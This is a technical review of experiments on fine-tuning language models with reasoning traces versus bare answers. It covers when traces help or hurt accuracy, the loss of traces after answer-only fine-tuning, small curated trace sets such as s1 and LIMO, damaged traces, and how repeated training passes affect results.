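Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, on each of 18 datasets. The datasets covered maths word problems, commonsense questions, sentiment and topic classification, paraphrase detection, sentence inference, word senses and pronoun resolution. For each dataset, GPT-3.5 wrote traces until 20,000 examples had one that ended in the right answer. One copy of LLaMA-2-7B learned to write the trace and then the answer, and another learned from the same examples with the traces removed. At test time, each copy answered every question ten times, and its most common answer was scored.

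Traces lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 datasets. They raised it by more than 40 points on all four maths datasets, including 50.9 points on GSM8K, and by less on two sets of school science questions. The losses were smaller than the maths gains. Accuracy fell by 9.2 points on QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing, and by 0.2 points on a set of product reviews.

GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so many of them must have appeared several times among the 20,000 examples, with different traces. Ho and colleagues had found that extra traces for the same question help, whereas repeating a bare answer adds no new information. Part of the 50.9-point gain may therefore come from having several solutions to each problem.

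Training on traces also made the student's confidence more accurate on 12 of the 18 datasets. Zhu and colleagues measured the student's confidence as the share of its ten answers that agreed, and compared this with how often such answers were right. On the five datasets with the largest improvement, four of them in maths, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 51 points after answer-only training and 6 points after trace training.

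To find out why traces did harm, the team took three tasks where traces had lowered accuracy and replaced them with 32 to 55 blank tokens. Accuracy returned to about the answer-only level, so the harm came from the content of the traces, not the extra tokens. The team then read 100 cases that only the answer-only student got right. The trace-trained student's reasoning was illogical in 57, focused on the wrong point in 18, and only restated the question in 23. In the other 2, its answer contradicted its reasoning. For example, when the student had to classify the question "What position did Willie Davis play in baseball?" by topic, it wrote that the question was about Davis's position and chose "entity" instead of "human being". A task like this has no intermediate result to write down, so a trace adds a chance of error without making the answer easier.

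### Two rules for predicting the gain

Zhu and colleagues proposed that traces help more on harder tasks and fitted two straight lines to their results. One predicts the gain from the average length $L$ of the traces that LLaMA-2-7B wrote for a task before fine-tuning, when prompted with worked examples from three other tasks:

$$\text{gain} = 0.0029\,L - 0.5567.$$

The gain is a fraction, so 0.1 means 10 points. It is zero at $L = 0.5567 / 0.0029$, or about 192, and reaches 31 points at $L = 300$. The paper does not state the unit of length, but it is probably characters, because the average trace for Winogrande, a pronoun task, has a length of 233 in one table and 32 tokens in another. The break-even trace would then be about 35 words long.

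Trace length has a correlation of 0.71 with the gain, which accounts for about half of the variation between datasets. But when GPT-3.5 wrote the traces, their length had almost no correlation with the gain (0.001). Zhu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's earlier training on similar questions influenced how much it wrote. The rule may therefore give meaningless predictions for traces from another model.

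The other rule uses the answer-only accuracy $A$. The paper prints it as $0.8031\,A + 0.6730$, which cannot be right, because it predicts a gain of 107 points for a student that already scores 50%. The paper's text and its plot both have the gain falling as $A$ rises, so the sign should almost certainly be a minus:

$$\text{gain} = 0.6730 - 0.8031\,A.$$

The corrected rule predicts a gain of 51 points at an answer-only accuracy of 20%, no change at about 84%, and a loss of 9 points at 95%.

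The correlation here is stronger, at 0.93 in size, but some of it is built in. The gain is the accuracy with traces minus $A$, so $A$ is on both sides of the equation. Adding $A$ to both sides gives

$$\text{accuracy with traces} = 0.673 + 0.197\,A.$$

By this formula, a student that scores 20% without traces would score 71% with them, and one that scores 90% would score 85%. Accuracy with traces therefore depends only weakly on $A$. Even if it did not depend on $A$ at all, tasks with a low $A$ would still show the largest gains because they have the most room for improvement.

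### How far the results carry over to newer models

Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison on six of the datasets with Qwen-7B, a larger LLaMA-2 and a chat version of LLaMA-2. Training on traces still lowered every model's accuracy on some tasks. The same happened when stronger models wrote the traces, when two other people wrote the prompts, and when the student trained on several tasks at once. On three datasets, tuning the learning rate and the number of training passes never turned a loss in accuracy into a gain, but it cut the loss on QQP from 9.2 to 4.7 points, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

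All of these student models are now very old, and their maths gains do not carry over to newer ones. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, solved 95.3% of a sample of GSM8K problems before any fine-tuning. It therefore cannot gain 50 points on that dataset, although it might on harder problems.

The losses on classification have persisted. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) tested models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that training them to write the trace, whether before or after the answer, gave consistently lower accuracy than answer-only training. Wadhwa and colleagues had found that putting the trace after the answer raised accuracy. Only one method, which the paper calls Align, consistently did better than answer-only training, by balancing learning the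 labels against learning the traces.

A student model that can already reason does not necessarily learn better from traces. In Su and colleagues' dementia experiments, the more reasoning-oriented model, Qwen3-8B, averaged 0.640 across 252 matched pairs of runs, while the older Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.647.

### Students from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters

Boizard and colleagues also varied the student's size. Their teacher, Qwen3-235B, answered the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off. The students were Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes, each trained on outputs for either 1.3 million general prompts or 300,000 maths prompts. Before comparing students at equal computation, the team compared students of the same size trained on the same number of examples. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, from training on outputs with reasoning on instead of off.

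| Training prompts | Test questions | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | General, open-ended | +16.4 | +23.5 | +12.5 | +14.0 | +8.1 |
| General | General, multiple-choice | −6.1 | −0.2 | +3.6 | +5.2 | +8.1 |
| General | Maths, open-ended | +4.7 | +19.6 | +15.5 | +21.3 | +21.1 |
| General | Maths, multiple-choice | +1.3 | +14.8 | +10.6 | +21.8 | +14.7 |
| Maths | General, open-ended | −23.6 | −12.5 | −11.2 | −6.1 | −1.6 |
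| Maths | General, multiple-choice | −14.9 | −8.1 | −0.5 | +6.6 | +8.7 |
| Maths | Maths, open-ended | −5.3 | +3.2 | +12.0 | +14.0 | +14.9 |
| Maths | Maths, multiple-choice | −8.2 | +2.2 | +7.0 | +8.4 | +7.6 |

Reasoning outputs gave higher accuracy in 28 of the 40 comparisons. The number rose with model size, from three of eight at 0.5B to five at 1.5B, six at 3B, and seven at both 7B and 14B.

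The training prompts also mattered. Students that learned to reason from maths alone did worse on general open-ended questions at every size. The drop was smaller for larger students, and the smallest fell to 8.2%. Long maths traces caused the drop. The maths content cannot explain it, because with reasoning off, students trained on the same maths prompts scored higher on those questions than students trained on general prompts.

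With reasoning off, the teacher still showed its work on many prompts. For a problem about evaluating a limit, it wrote a worked solution of 1,417 characters with reasoning off and 11,225 with reasoning on. For a question about a passage on antennas, it wrote a single sentence containing the answer with reasoning off. The maths rows therefore compare long traces with short ones, and the "off" students can also write steps at test time. If short solutions are better than bare answers, as the GSM8K results of Cobbe and colleagues suggest, the gain from traces over bare answers would be larger than in these rows.

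Small students may do badly because they cannot follow long traces to the end. At every size, the reasoning-trained students' wrong answers were longer than their right ones, about 2 times as long at 0.5B and 1.5 times at 14B. The smaller students often restated the problem or pursued dead ends. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) compared ten Llama and Qwen students and found that the small ones tended to learn more from short traces and the large ones from long traces. Small students could also do worse with a 72-billion-parameter teacher than with a 3-billion-parameter one.

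*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found this disadvantage of strong teachers in eight of eleven tasks on which distillation helped. A student's size thus affects both whether traces help and which traces it can use.

### Results at equal computation

Training on longer outputs takes more computation, and Boizard and colleagues found that a developer would usually do better to use that computation to train a larger student with reasoning off. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7B student trained with reasoning off was about as accurate as a 3B student trained with reasoning on, whose training took five times as much computation. On open-ended maths, a 7B student with reasoning off matched a 1.5B student with reasoning on, whose training took only 1.6 times as much computation.

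The paper makes two conflicting claims about the largest students. One is that no reasoning-trained student of any size matched the accuracy of the other method for the same training computation. The other is that, from 7B upwards, reasoning gave the best accuracy for the computation used in training on open-ended tasks. Both claims are consistent with a gap that narrows as students get larger.

On open-ended tasks, reasoning-trained students wrote about 7 times as much as students that used a similar amount of computation, and on multiple-choice tasks they wrote 10 to 15 times as much. For the computation they used to answer, they were competitive on open-ended tasks but well behind on most multiple-choice ones. The same division appeared when the team added one test of each format in law, programming and physics to separate the effect of answer format from that of subject. On a code-summarising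 test, a 7B reasoning student matched answer-only training at the same computation per answer. On multiple-choice programming questions, a 3B reasoning student needed ten times as much computation per answer as a 7B student that had similar accuracy with reasoning off.

These comparisons use the saved computation for a larger model. A developer could instead use it for more answer-only examples, but the experiment does not show how well that would work.

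### Mixing outputs with and without reasoning

Boizard and colleagues trained students first on outputs with reasoning off and then on ones with reasoning on, keeping the total number of examples the same. Students got most of the accuracy gain from reasoning, with much less training compute, when only a quarter to a half of the examples had reasoning on. The main exceptions were the two smallest students on general multiple-choice questions.

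When the two kinds of output were shuffled together, with 25% to 50% reasoning examples, students became more accurate at maths but still gave short answers, so they cost no more to run. Above 50%, they switched to writing long traces almost every time. At 75%, they were slightly less accurate than students trained on the same proportions in sequence. The main findings also held with a different teacher and three sizes of Gemma 3 student.

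In the simple theoretical bound for mixed datasets, each trace is worth the same number of answers, no matter how many traces the learner already has. These students instead gained most from the first traces. But even a quarter of the general collection is about 325,000 traces, so the result is weak evidence about training with only a few hundred.

### Which tasks gain from traces

Gains from training on reasoning traces are associated with three features of a task: it takes several steps that depend on one another, its answer is open-ended, and answer-only accuracy is low. The four maths datasets of Zhu and colleagues probably had all three features, so their results cannot show how much each one contributes.

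Boizard and colleagues' results help separate the effect of steps that depend on one another from the effect of the answer format. After training on general prompts, students of 1.5B and above gained 11 to 22 points on multiple-choice maths, close to the 16 to 21 points they gained on open-ended maths. They gained at most 8 points on general multiple-choice questions. Boizard and colleagues conclude that the answer format predicts the value of reasoning better than the subject does. Their data support this for running costs, but for accuracy, dependent steps seem to matter more than whether the student can see a list of options.

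The importance of dependent steps also fits the parity and addition experiments, where traces helped by making each new token depend on only a few earlier ones. It fits the losses that Ho and colleagues saw on commonsense questions as well. However, in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap*, distillation had little or no benefit on four logic tasks, including ones that require working out the order of five or seven objects. A task can therefore require several steps without a student learning anything useful from the teacher's traces. The comparison was with the student before distillation, which could already write steps, so it does not measure how answer-only training would have done. In theory, trace training can also do harm when no rule available to the learner can reproduce the traces.

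Low answer-only accuracy is easy to measure but unreliable by itself. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model for images and text, both with and without traces to detect harmful content. The last column of the table applies Zhu and colleagues' corrected rule. The comparison is rough because the scores are macro-F1, which averages a score for each class and differs somewhat from accuracy.

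| Dataset | Answers only | With traces | Change | Change predicted by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuPHI | **90.0** | 78.4 | −11.6 | −5.0 |
| FHM | 60.4 | **61.9** | +1.5 | +18.8 |
| Harm-C | **74.2** | 38.3 | −35.9 | +7.7 |
| Harm-P | **66.0** | 54.3 | −11.7 | +14.3 |

(The paper's text gives 88.4 for the first answer-only score.) The rule predicts gains on three datasets, but traces caused large losses on two and a very small gain on the third. Harmful content can be hard to recognise even when recognising it takes no chain of calculations. A low score may also come from noisy labels or from gaps in the student's knowledge, and traces don't necessarily fix either.

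A practical first step is to fine-tune on answers alone, as *Fine-Tuned Thoughts* recommends. If the model then does well, traces can't help much. If it does badly on a task where each step depends on the result of the previous one, traces are worth testing.

### When a model stops reasoning

Developers have trained many current models, after pretraining, to write a trace between special markers before they answer. Fine-tuning such a model on answers alone can remove the reasoning it already does, rather than leave it unchanged. Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) reported an early sign of this in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. After fine-tuning, mostly on answers without steps, Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often became less accurate when prompted to reason step by step, with the largest declines in the smallest model.

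Twist and colleagues use the term "reasoning-trace collapse" for the loss of complete, non-empty traces. They fine-tuned four reasoning models on 2,674 chemistry questions. Each target contained a short explanation and an answer but nothing between the reasoning markers. They tested each model on 256 new chemistry questions, 256 GSM8K problems and 256 programming tasks. The table shows the scores before and after fine-tuning, using each model's default format.

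| Model | Complete traces, chemistry | Accuracy, chemistry | Complete traces, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73.0% → 0% | 28.9% → 54.1% | 98.4% → 60.2% | 95.3% → 79.5% |
| Llama-R1-8B | 57.4% → 0.2% | 32.4% → 54.5% | 93.8% → 58.6% | 85.9% → 69.9% |
| Nemotron-7B | 73.0% → 0% | 34.0% → 53.5% | 100% → 99.4% | 94.5% → 92.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 83.6% → 59.2% | 23.8% → 19.9% | 99.6% → 44.9% | 96.5% → 41.4% |

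Three of the models almost completely stopped writing traces on chemistry questions, yet their chemistry accuracy rose by about 20 to 25 points. Some of the gain came from finishing more often. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B failed to complete its trace on 27% of the chemistry questions, and it got 39.6% of the others right. The fine-tuned models also still gave a visible explanation, in which they could work through the problem.

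The damage appeared on GSM8K, which was not part of the training. But skipping the trace does not seem to have caused the lower accuracy in every model. Olmo-3-7B's errors came mostly from unfinished traces, and none of those responses counted as correct. Qwen3-8B left 18% of its traces unfinished. If those responses also all counted as wrong, it must have got about 93% of the problems right when it skipped the trace, and its lost accuracy would be due mainly to unfinished traces. Llama-R1-8B never left a trace unfinished, and its accuracy was about 61% without a trace and 76% with one. That gap does not measure how much the traces helped, because the model may have skipped them on different kinds of problem.

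The collapse also occurred in the larger Qwen3-14B, and in Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning on maths or code instead of chemistry. It was often strongest on the kind of task in the training set. Lower learning rates delayed the collapse, but the models then learned less chemistry.

### Leaving the trace out of the loss

The loss on one example shows how the collapse can happen. Let $\varnothing$ be an empty trace between the reasoning markers, and $y$ the explanation and answer. If the target includes the empty trace, the loss is

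$$\ell(\varnothing \mid x) + \ell(y \mid x, \varnothing).$$

Including an empty trace in the targets directly trains the model to write nothing between the markers, while omitting the markers trains it to begin with the explanation. Twist and colleagues found that the safer format depended on the model. Qwen3-8B kept 96% of its traces on GSM8K when the targets omitted the markers and 60% when they included an empty trace. For Llama-R1-8B and Olmo-3-7B, including an empty trace was safer.

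One remedy is loss masking, which keeps the empty trace in the input but drops its term from the loss, leaving only $\ell(y \mid x, \varnothing)$. A variant also drops the question's tokens from the loss. Another remedy is to have a teacher model, GPT-5-mini, write a trace for each example from its question and answer. This worked for 90% of the examples. The table gives accuracy in percent after each treatment.

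| Model | Test | No remedy | Trace masked | Trace and question masked | Teacher's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chemistry | **54.1** | 42.8 | 45.1 | 50.8 |
| | GSM8K | 79.5 | 96.5 | 96.5 | **96.7** |
| Llama-R1-8B | Chemistry | 54.5 | 41.8 | 38.9 | **55.3** |
| | GSM8K | 69.9 | 71.7 | **77.5** | 68.4 |
| Nemotron-7B | Chemistry | **53.5** | 44.3 | 50.0 | 44.7 |
| | GSM8K | 92.4 | **94.7** | 92.6 | 92.8 |
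| Olmo-3-7B | Chemistry | 19.9 | 20.7 | **31.8** | 10.9 |
| | GSM8K | 41.4 | **64.8** | 49.8 | 21.1 |

Most of these scores have a margin of 4 to 7 points. Masking preserved more than half of the chemistry traces in every model but usually lowered chemistry accuracy. The teacher's traces preserved nearly all of them in three models but made Olmo-3-7B much worse. Adding the teacher's traces never clearly improved performance on the new task compared with training without them, so their benefit was in preserving what the model could already do.

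With the markers omitted, Qwen3-8B scored 52.3% on chemistry and 96.3% on GSM8K, as good as any of the remedies on both tests. The model still wrote no traces for chemistry questions, so this option suits a user who cares about accuracy and does not need to read the reasoning.

*Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a reasoning model does not need traces in its training data, although collapse might imply that it does. Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models on 1,000 tasks that required calls to tools such as financial databases. Every example contained a trace $r$. One version of each model trained on the full loss, $\ell(r \mid x) + \ell(y \mid x, r)$, where $y$ now stands for the tool calls and the answer. The other trained only on $\ell(y \mid x, r)$, so the trace was part of its input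 but it was not trained to generate it. The test had 200 tasks, with at most eight turns for each.

| Measure | 4B, before | 4B, trace masked | 4B, full loss | 9B, before | 9B, trace masked | 9B, full loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a final answer | 41.0% | **59.5%** | 35.0% | 53.5% | **86.0%** | 17.5% |
| Numbers matching the reference | 5.5% | **9.8%** | 5.9% | 5.9% | **8.3%** | 6.4% |

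After learning to write the traces, both models were less likely to give a final answer, right or wrong, than before fine-tuning (first row). The difference in correctness (second row) is much less certain, because for the 9B model it is about the size of the statistical error. The 9B model made an average of 6.7 tool calls per task after training on the full loss and 4.0 after training with the trace masked, so the full-loss version may often have run out of turns before answering.

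Ouajdi and colleagues suggest that the way the traces were written may explain the result. Another model wrote them after the tool calls had succeeded, to describe how the calls supported the answer. The traces therefore describe things that a model cannot yet know when it has to choose its next call.

This would reconcile the two studies. In both, masking kept the training target from replacing the model's own reasoning with something less useful: an empty trace in the chemistry data and a description written in hindsight in the tool-use data. On this account, a model that already reasons gains from a trace only if the trace is better than the one it would have written. The chemistry results are compatible with this, since GPT-5-mini also saw the answers before it wrote its traces, and those traces did not clearly improve accuracy.

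The explanation is untested, and the studies differ in other ways. Ouajdi and colleagues used a learning rate 20 times as high, which could have overwritten more of the models' earlier training, and they did not train a version without traces in the input. Researchers could test the explanation directly by fine-tuning one reasoning model on the same questions with the trace masked, with traces written in hindsight, and with traces written before the answer was known. Repeating this at several training-set sizes would also give a data ratio for models that already reason, which neither study provides.

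## What a trace must contain, and how few are enough

In early 2025, two teams reported that training a pretrained model on about a thousand reasoning traces could make it strong at competition maths. Their traces are much longer than the written solutions in GSM8K. Many run to thousands of tokens and include false starts, checks and changes of approach.

### A thousand long traces

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) began with 59,029 questions from 16 sources, more than half of them maths problems. Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model wrote a trace and an answer for each. The team discarded badly formatted examples and every question that either of two Qwen2.5 models could solve. They then repeatedly picked a subject at random and drew one of its questions from the remaining 24,496, favouring those with long traces. These questions and 384 examples from sources the team trusted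 made up the final set of 1,000 questions on 50 subjects.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) chose 817 problems from a pool of tens of millions. They removed problems that a small maths model could solve in a few attempts, then kept those that strong reasoning models often got wrong. They collected solutions from people and several models, kept those with correct answers, and selected for clear structure, full explanation and frequent checking.

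Both teams fine-tuned the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Before s1 | After s1 | Before LIMO | After LIMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 competition problems) | 26.7 | **50.0** | 16.5 | **57.1** |
| MATH500 (competition problems of mixed difficulty) | 84.0 | **92.6** | 79.4 | **94.8** |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0 | **56.6** | 48.0 | **66.7** |

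The two "before" columns describe the same model, so the ten-point gap between them on AIME comes from differences in how the teams ran the test, and the gains are larger than that gap. Muennighoff and colleagues also raised their model's AIME score to 56.7% without further training, by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model would have stopped reasoning.

Training on all 59,000 traces gave 53.3% on AIME, one problem more than training on the selected 1,000. Training on a random 1,000 gave 36.7%, four problems fewer than the selected set. Selection therefore seems to have made up for using far less data in training, but the team still had to produce all 59,000 traces before choosing among them.

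Neither team trained the model on the same questions with answers alone, so their results show how few traces are enough to reach a given score, but not how many answer-only examples it would take to match it.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare long and short solutions in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, which had only been pretrained, on about 20,000 maths questions. With long traces, it scored 66.0% on AIME 2024. With only the short worked solution that followed each trace, it scored 17.0%, barely above its 14.7% before this training. Just 2,500 long traces were enough for 61.7%. Reaching that score would therefore take more than eight times as many short solutions as long traces, if short solutions could reach it at all. Some of this advantage probably comes from test-time computation.

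### Teaching or eliciting

Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that their model had already learned to reason during pretraining, and that the 1,000 traces only activated this ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) repeats the claim, and Ye and colleagues argue something similar. The alternative is that the traces teach a skill the model lacked but could learn quickly.

Accuracy before training cannot settle the matter, because a model may score equally badly whether a skill is hidden or missing. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information the model absorbs from the training set:

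$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\ell_i - L_{\text{final}}\big).$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ just before the model first trains on it, and $L_{\text{final}}$ is the trained model's average loss on new examples. Suppose the loss starts at 2.0 and ends at 0.2. If it drops to 0.2 after ten examples, the total is at most 10 × 1.8 = 18. If it falls steadily over 1,000 examples, the total is about 900. A small total is more consistent with eliciting an existing ability than with teaching a new one, though Donoway and colleagues warn that learning a new output format also causes a quick early drop. They work through toy models, so they do not classify s1 or LIMO.

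If traces only elicit skills the model learned in pretraining, a thousand of them should do little for a task that pretraining did not cover. They should help with such a task if they can teach new skills, as long as they contain the necessary steps.

None of these studies tests a large model on a task that was certainly absent from its pretraining. The nearest test compares two models with different pretraining. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the LIMO traces, and it scored 10.0% on AIME 2024. Qwen2.5, a newer model of the same size and architecture whose pretraining contained more and better maths, scored 57.1%. We would expect this gap if the traces elicit ability the model already has. But we would also expect it if the traces teach something new that depends on earlier knowledge, since a student who has not learned algebra would fail to learn from olympiad solutions. The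 result shows that the traces need a foundation, but it doesn't rule out that they add to it.

To separate the effect of a trace's subject from that of its reasoning method, Ren and colleagues trained models on traces from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-14B-Base rose from 14.7% to 41.7% and Qwen3-8B-Base from 12.0% to 26.0%. InternLM2.5-20B, a weaker model despite its size, barely improved, from 1.7% to 2.3%, although traces about maths took it to 16.7%. The game cannot have taught the Qwen models geometry or number theory, so they must have had that knowledge already. The traces got them to use it by trying an approach, checking it and going back. InternLM2.5-20B seems to have needed to learn the maths as well.

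Lee and colleagues trained small transformers from random weights, with no pretraining at all. These models did learn to add from traces, but they learned very little from a thousand traces compared with what s1 and LIMO seemed to achieve.

However, Yu and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on traces increased the number of problems a model could solve when given many attempts. This is hard to explain if the traces only made existing successes more frequent.

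### What happens when the traces are damaged

If traces mostly elicit a way of working, errors in their content should do limited harm. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They first found that training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1 raised its AIME 2024 score from 16.7% to 56.7%. They then took 4,618 correct maths traces from another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, altered the set in one way at a time, and trained a fresh copy of the student model on each version.

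| Training traces | AIME 2024 | Average of four maths tests | Change from unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 16.7 | 56.7 | −9.6 |
| Unaltered | **40.0** | **66.3** | |
| Wrong final answers | 30.0 | 63.1 | −3.2 |
| Half of digits random | 36.7 | 64.2 | −2.1 |
| 70% of digits random | 30.0 | 62.0 | −4.3 |
| All digits random | 0.0 | 2.7 | −63.6 |
| All words like "wait" removed | 33.3 | 63.0 | −3.3 |
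| 67% of steps shuffled | 26.7 | 57.2 | −9.1 |
| All steps shuffled | 23.3 | 56.1 | −10.2 |
| 67% of steps deleted | 26.7 | 53.5 | −12.8 |
| All steps deleted | 13.3 | 49.5 | −16.8 |
| All steps swapped for ones from other traces | 10.0 | 44.5 | −21.8 |

Shuffling all the steps removed all the benefit of training, even though each step was still sound and about the right problem. More than 92% of that model's responses began with a phrase such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. With 67% of the steps deleted, the student wrote nine times as much as before training but was less accurate. So copying the length and vocabulary of reasoning was not enough. The examples with all the steps deleted still included a separate worked solution, so that row is another case where short solutions failed to help.

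The student may tolerate random digits because the correct digit remains the most likely one. If 70% of digits are replaced with random ones from 0 to 9, the correct digit still appears with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and each wrong digit with probability 0.07. When every digit is random, the correct digit is no more likely than any other, and the student learns to write nonsense.

Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and content does not, which is a little too strong. When they shuffled, deleted or swapped only a third of the steps, the average fell by 2.6 to 4.0 points, about as much as it did with wrong answers. The milder forms of damage also differ too little to rank, since one AIME problem moves the four-test average by 0.8 points.

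Later work supports the finding about wrong answers. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Olmo3-7B on traces with wrong final answers and another on the same number of traces with right ones, all from the same teacher. After 16 passes over the data, the model trained on wrong answers scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, 33.3% on AIME 2025 and 29.3% on GPQA, compared with 37.3%, 34.2% and 23.4% for the model trained on right answers. The teacher probably failed on harder questions, and training on those may have made up for the errors. A trace can also be mostly sound and still end in a wrong answer. In s1, an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the traces correct.

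Unrelated text, which contains no reasoning about the question, did lower accuracy in the video-language study by Singh and colleagues. Errors in content may also matter more when the student model does not already know the subject. That would explain why random digits did slow learning in the small transformers of Lee and colleagues, which had no earlier knowledge of arithmetic.

### Traces from the student and from a stronger teacher

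If a trace works by bringing out what the student can already do, one in the student's own style might work better than one from a stronger model. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) found some evidence for this in *Hint Tuning*, while training reasoning models to write less. The student solved the 1,000 s1 problems itself, and they kept only as much of each trace as a related model without long reasoning needed to reach the right answer.

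In one comparison, training on the student's own traces gave 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on HMMT 2025, another competition. Traces from DeepSeek-R1 gave 43.3% and 26.7%. Fan and colleagues' explanation is that a stronger model uses different notation, skips different steps and works at a different level of abstraction, so the student has to learn a new style as well as better reasoning.

These numbers are weak evidence because each test has about 30 problems, and training on another set of external traces gave 50.0% on HMMT, close to the result for the student's own traces. The student scored 73.3% on AIME 2025 before any of this training, so every version of the training lowered its score on that test.

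The paper's main results are more informative because they average 16 responses per problem over five maths tests. They cover students trained on s1.1, a version of the s1 data with traces from DeepSeek-R1.

| Student | Before training | Full R1 traces | Own traces, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | **59.3** | 51.4 | 56.4 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 40.7 | **43.4** | 40.7 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 48.3 | **51.8** | 48.0 |
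| R1-Distill-32B | 51.6 | **57.2** | 50.9 |

The three R1-Distill models had already learned from R1's traces, and training on more of these traces helped. The Qwen model had learned to reason in another way, and training on R1's traces lowered its score by 8 points. This pattern fits the mismatch explanation better than a general rule that a student's own traces are best. It also fits Ren and colleagues' finding that replacing a Qwen teacher with DeepSeek-R1 made little difference to a Qwen3 base model, which had no established style of reasoning after pretraining.

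A student's own traces have a further limit. If it trains on an unselected sample of them, the expected gradient at the start is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{r \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(r \mid x)\big] = 0.$$

The sampled traces change the weights in different directions, and these changes cancel out on average. Any systematic improvement has to come from choosing among the traces or editing them, as Fan and colleagues did by cutting them short.

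### More passes over fewer traces

The number of traces needed also depends on how often the student trains on each one. Kopiczko and colleagues gave three models 51,200 training updates, with one example per update, and varied only the number of different traces. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA.

| Different traces | Passes | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
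|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 12,800 | 4 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 6,400 | 8 | 36.5 | 33.4 | **29.1** |
| 3,200 | 16 | 38.5 | **37.6** | 25.7 |
| 800 | 64 | **38.9** | 34.4 | 18.7 |
| 400 | 128 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Kopiczko and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best for a single pass over all 51,200 traces, so the settings did not favour repetition. The gains from repetition levelled off once a model could predict nearly every token of its training traces, and they suggest stopping at that point. The two Qwen models lost accuracy with further training.

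Much of the improvement came from the model learning to finish its responses. After one pass, Olmo3-7B completed only 31% of its responses to GPQA questions within the 30,000-token limit. After 16 passes over 3,200 traces, it completed 99%. Accuracy among completed responses hardly changed, going from 43% to 41%. The model may still have reasoned better after 16 passes, because the questions it finished after one pass were probably easier.

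The number of examples needed therefore depends on the training schedule. Someone who trained Olmo3-7B for only one pass would conclude that it needs more than 51,200 traces to reach 38%, but 400 are enough with 128 passes. The data ratio also depends on the schedule, because training on bare answers can also take many passes. A fair learning curve uses the best number of passes for each method at each training-set size.

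New traces can still help when a model trains on each trace several times. With eight passes and the same number of updates, Ren and colleagues' 20,000 traces gave about 4 points more on AIME 2024 than their 2,500, though the larger set also had larger batches. How much extra traces help also depends on the model that wrote them. With 16 passes, going from 400 traces to 1,600 raised Olmo3-7B's average from 26.1% to 35.5% when an 8-billion-parameter model wrote them, but the average stayed at about 21% when a 0.6-billion-parameter model did.

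### Length, gaps and selection

Long traces beat short solutions in the experiments above, but a trace can be too long. Yu and colleagues' survey describes work by Wu and colleagues in which accuracy rises and then falls as traces get longer. The best length increases with task difficulty and decreases with model ability. Simulations with finite automata showed diminishing returns from revealing more of each trace.

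Some of a long trace is unnecessary. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (Hwang, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares cutting the middle out of each trace, which removes about 20% of all tokens, with keeping only the beginning or only the end. The table gives the average over AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and a maths test.

| Student and training set | Full trace | Beginning only | End only | Beginning and end |
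|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 1,000 traces | 73.5 | 73.7 | 71.8 | **75.2** |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, 100,000 traces | 65.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 | **67.5** |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, 100,000 traces | 59.0 | 58.2 | 52.7 | **60.0** |

The gains over full traces are only 1 to 2 points and may be due to chance, but the middle was not essential. Hwang and colleagues found that the middle often holds repeated checks and detours, whereas the beginning sets up the problem and the end settles the answer. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that deleting steps does harm, because they deleted steps throughout the trace. That broke many links between consecutive steps, while a single cut breaks only one.

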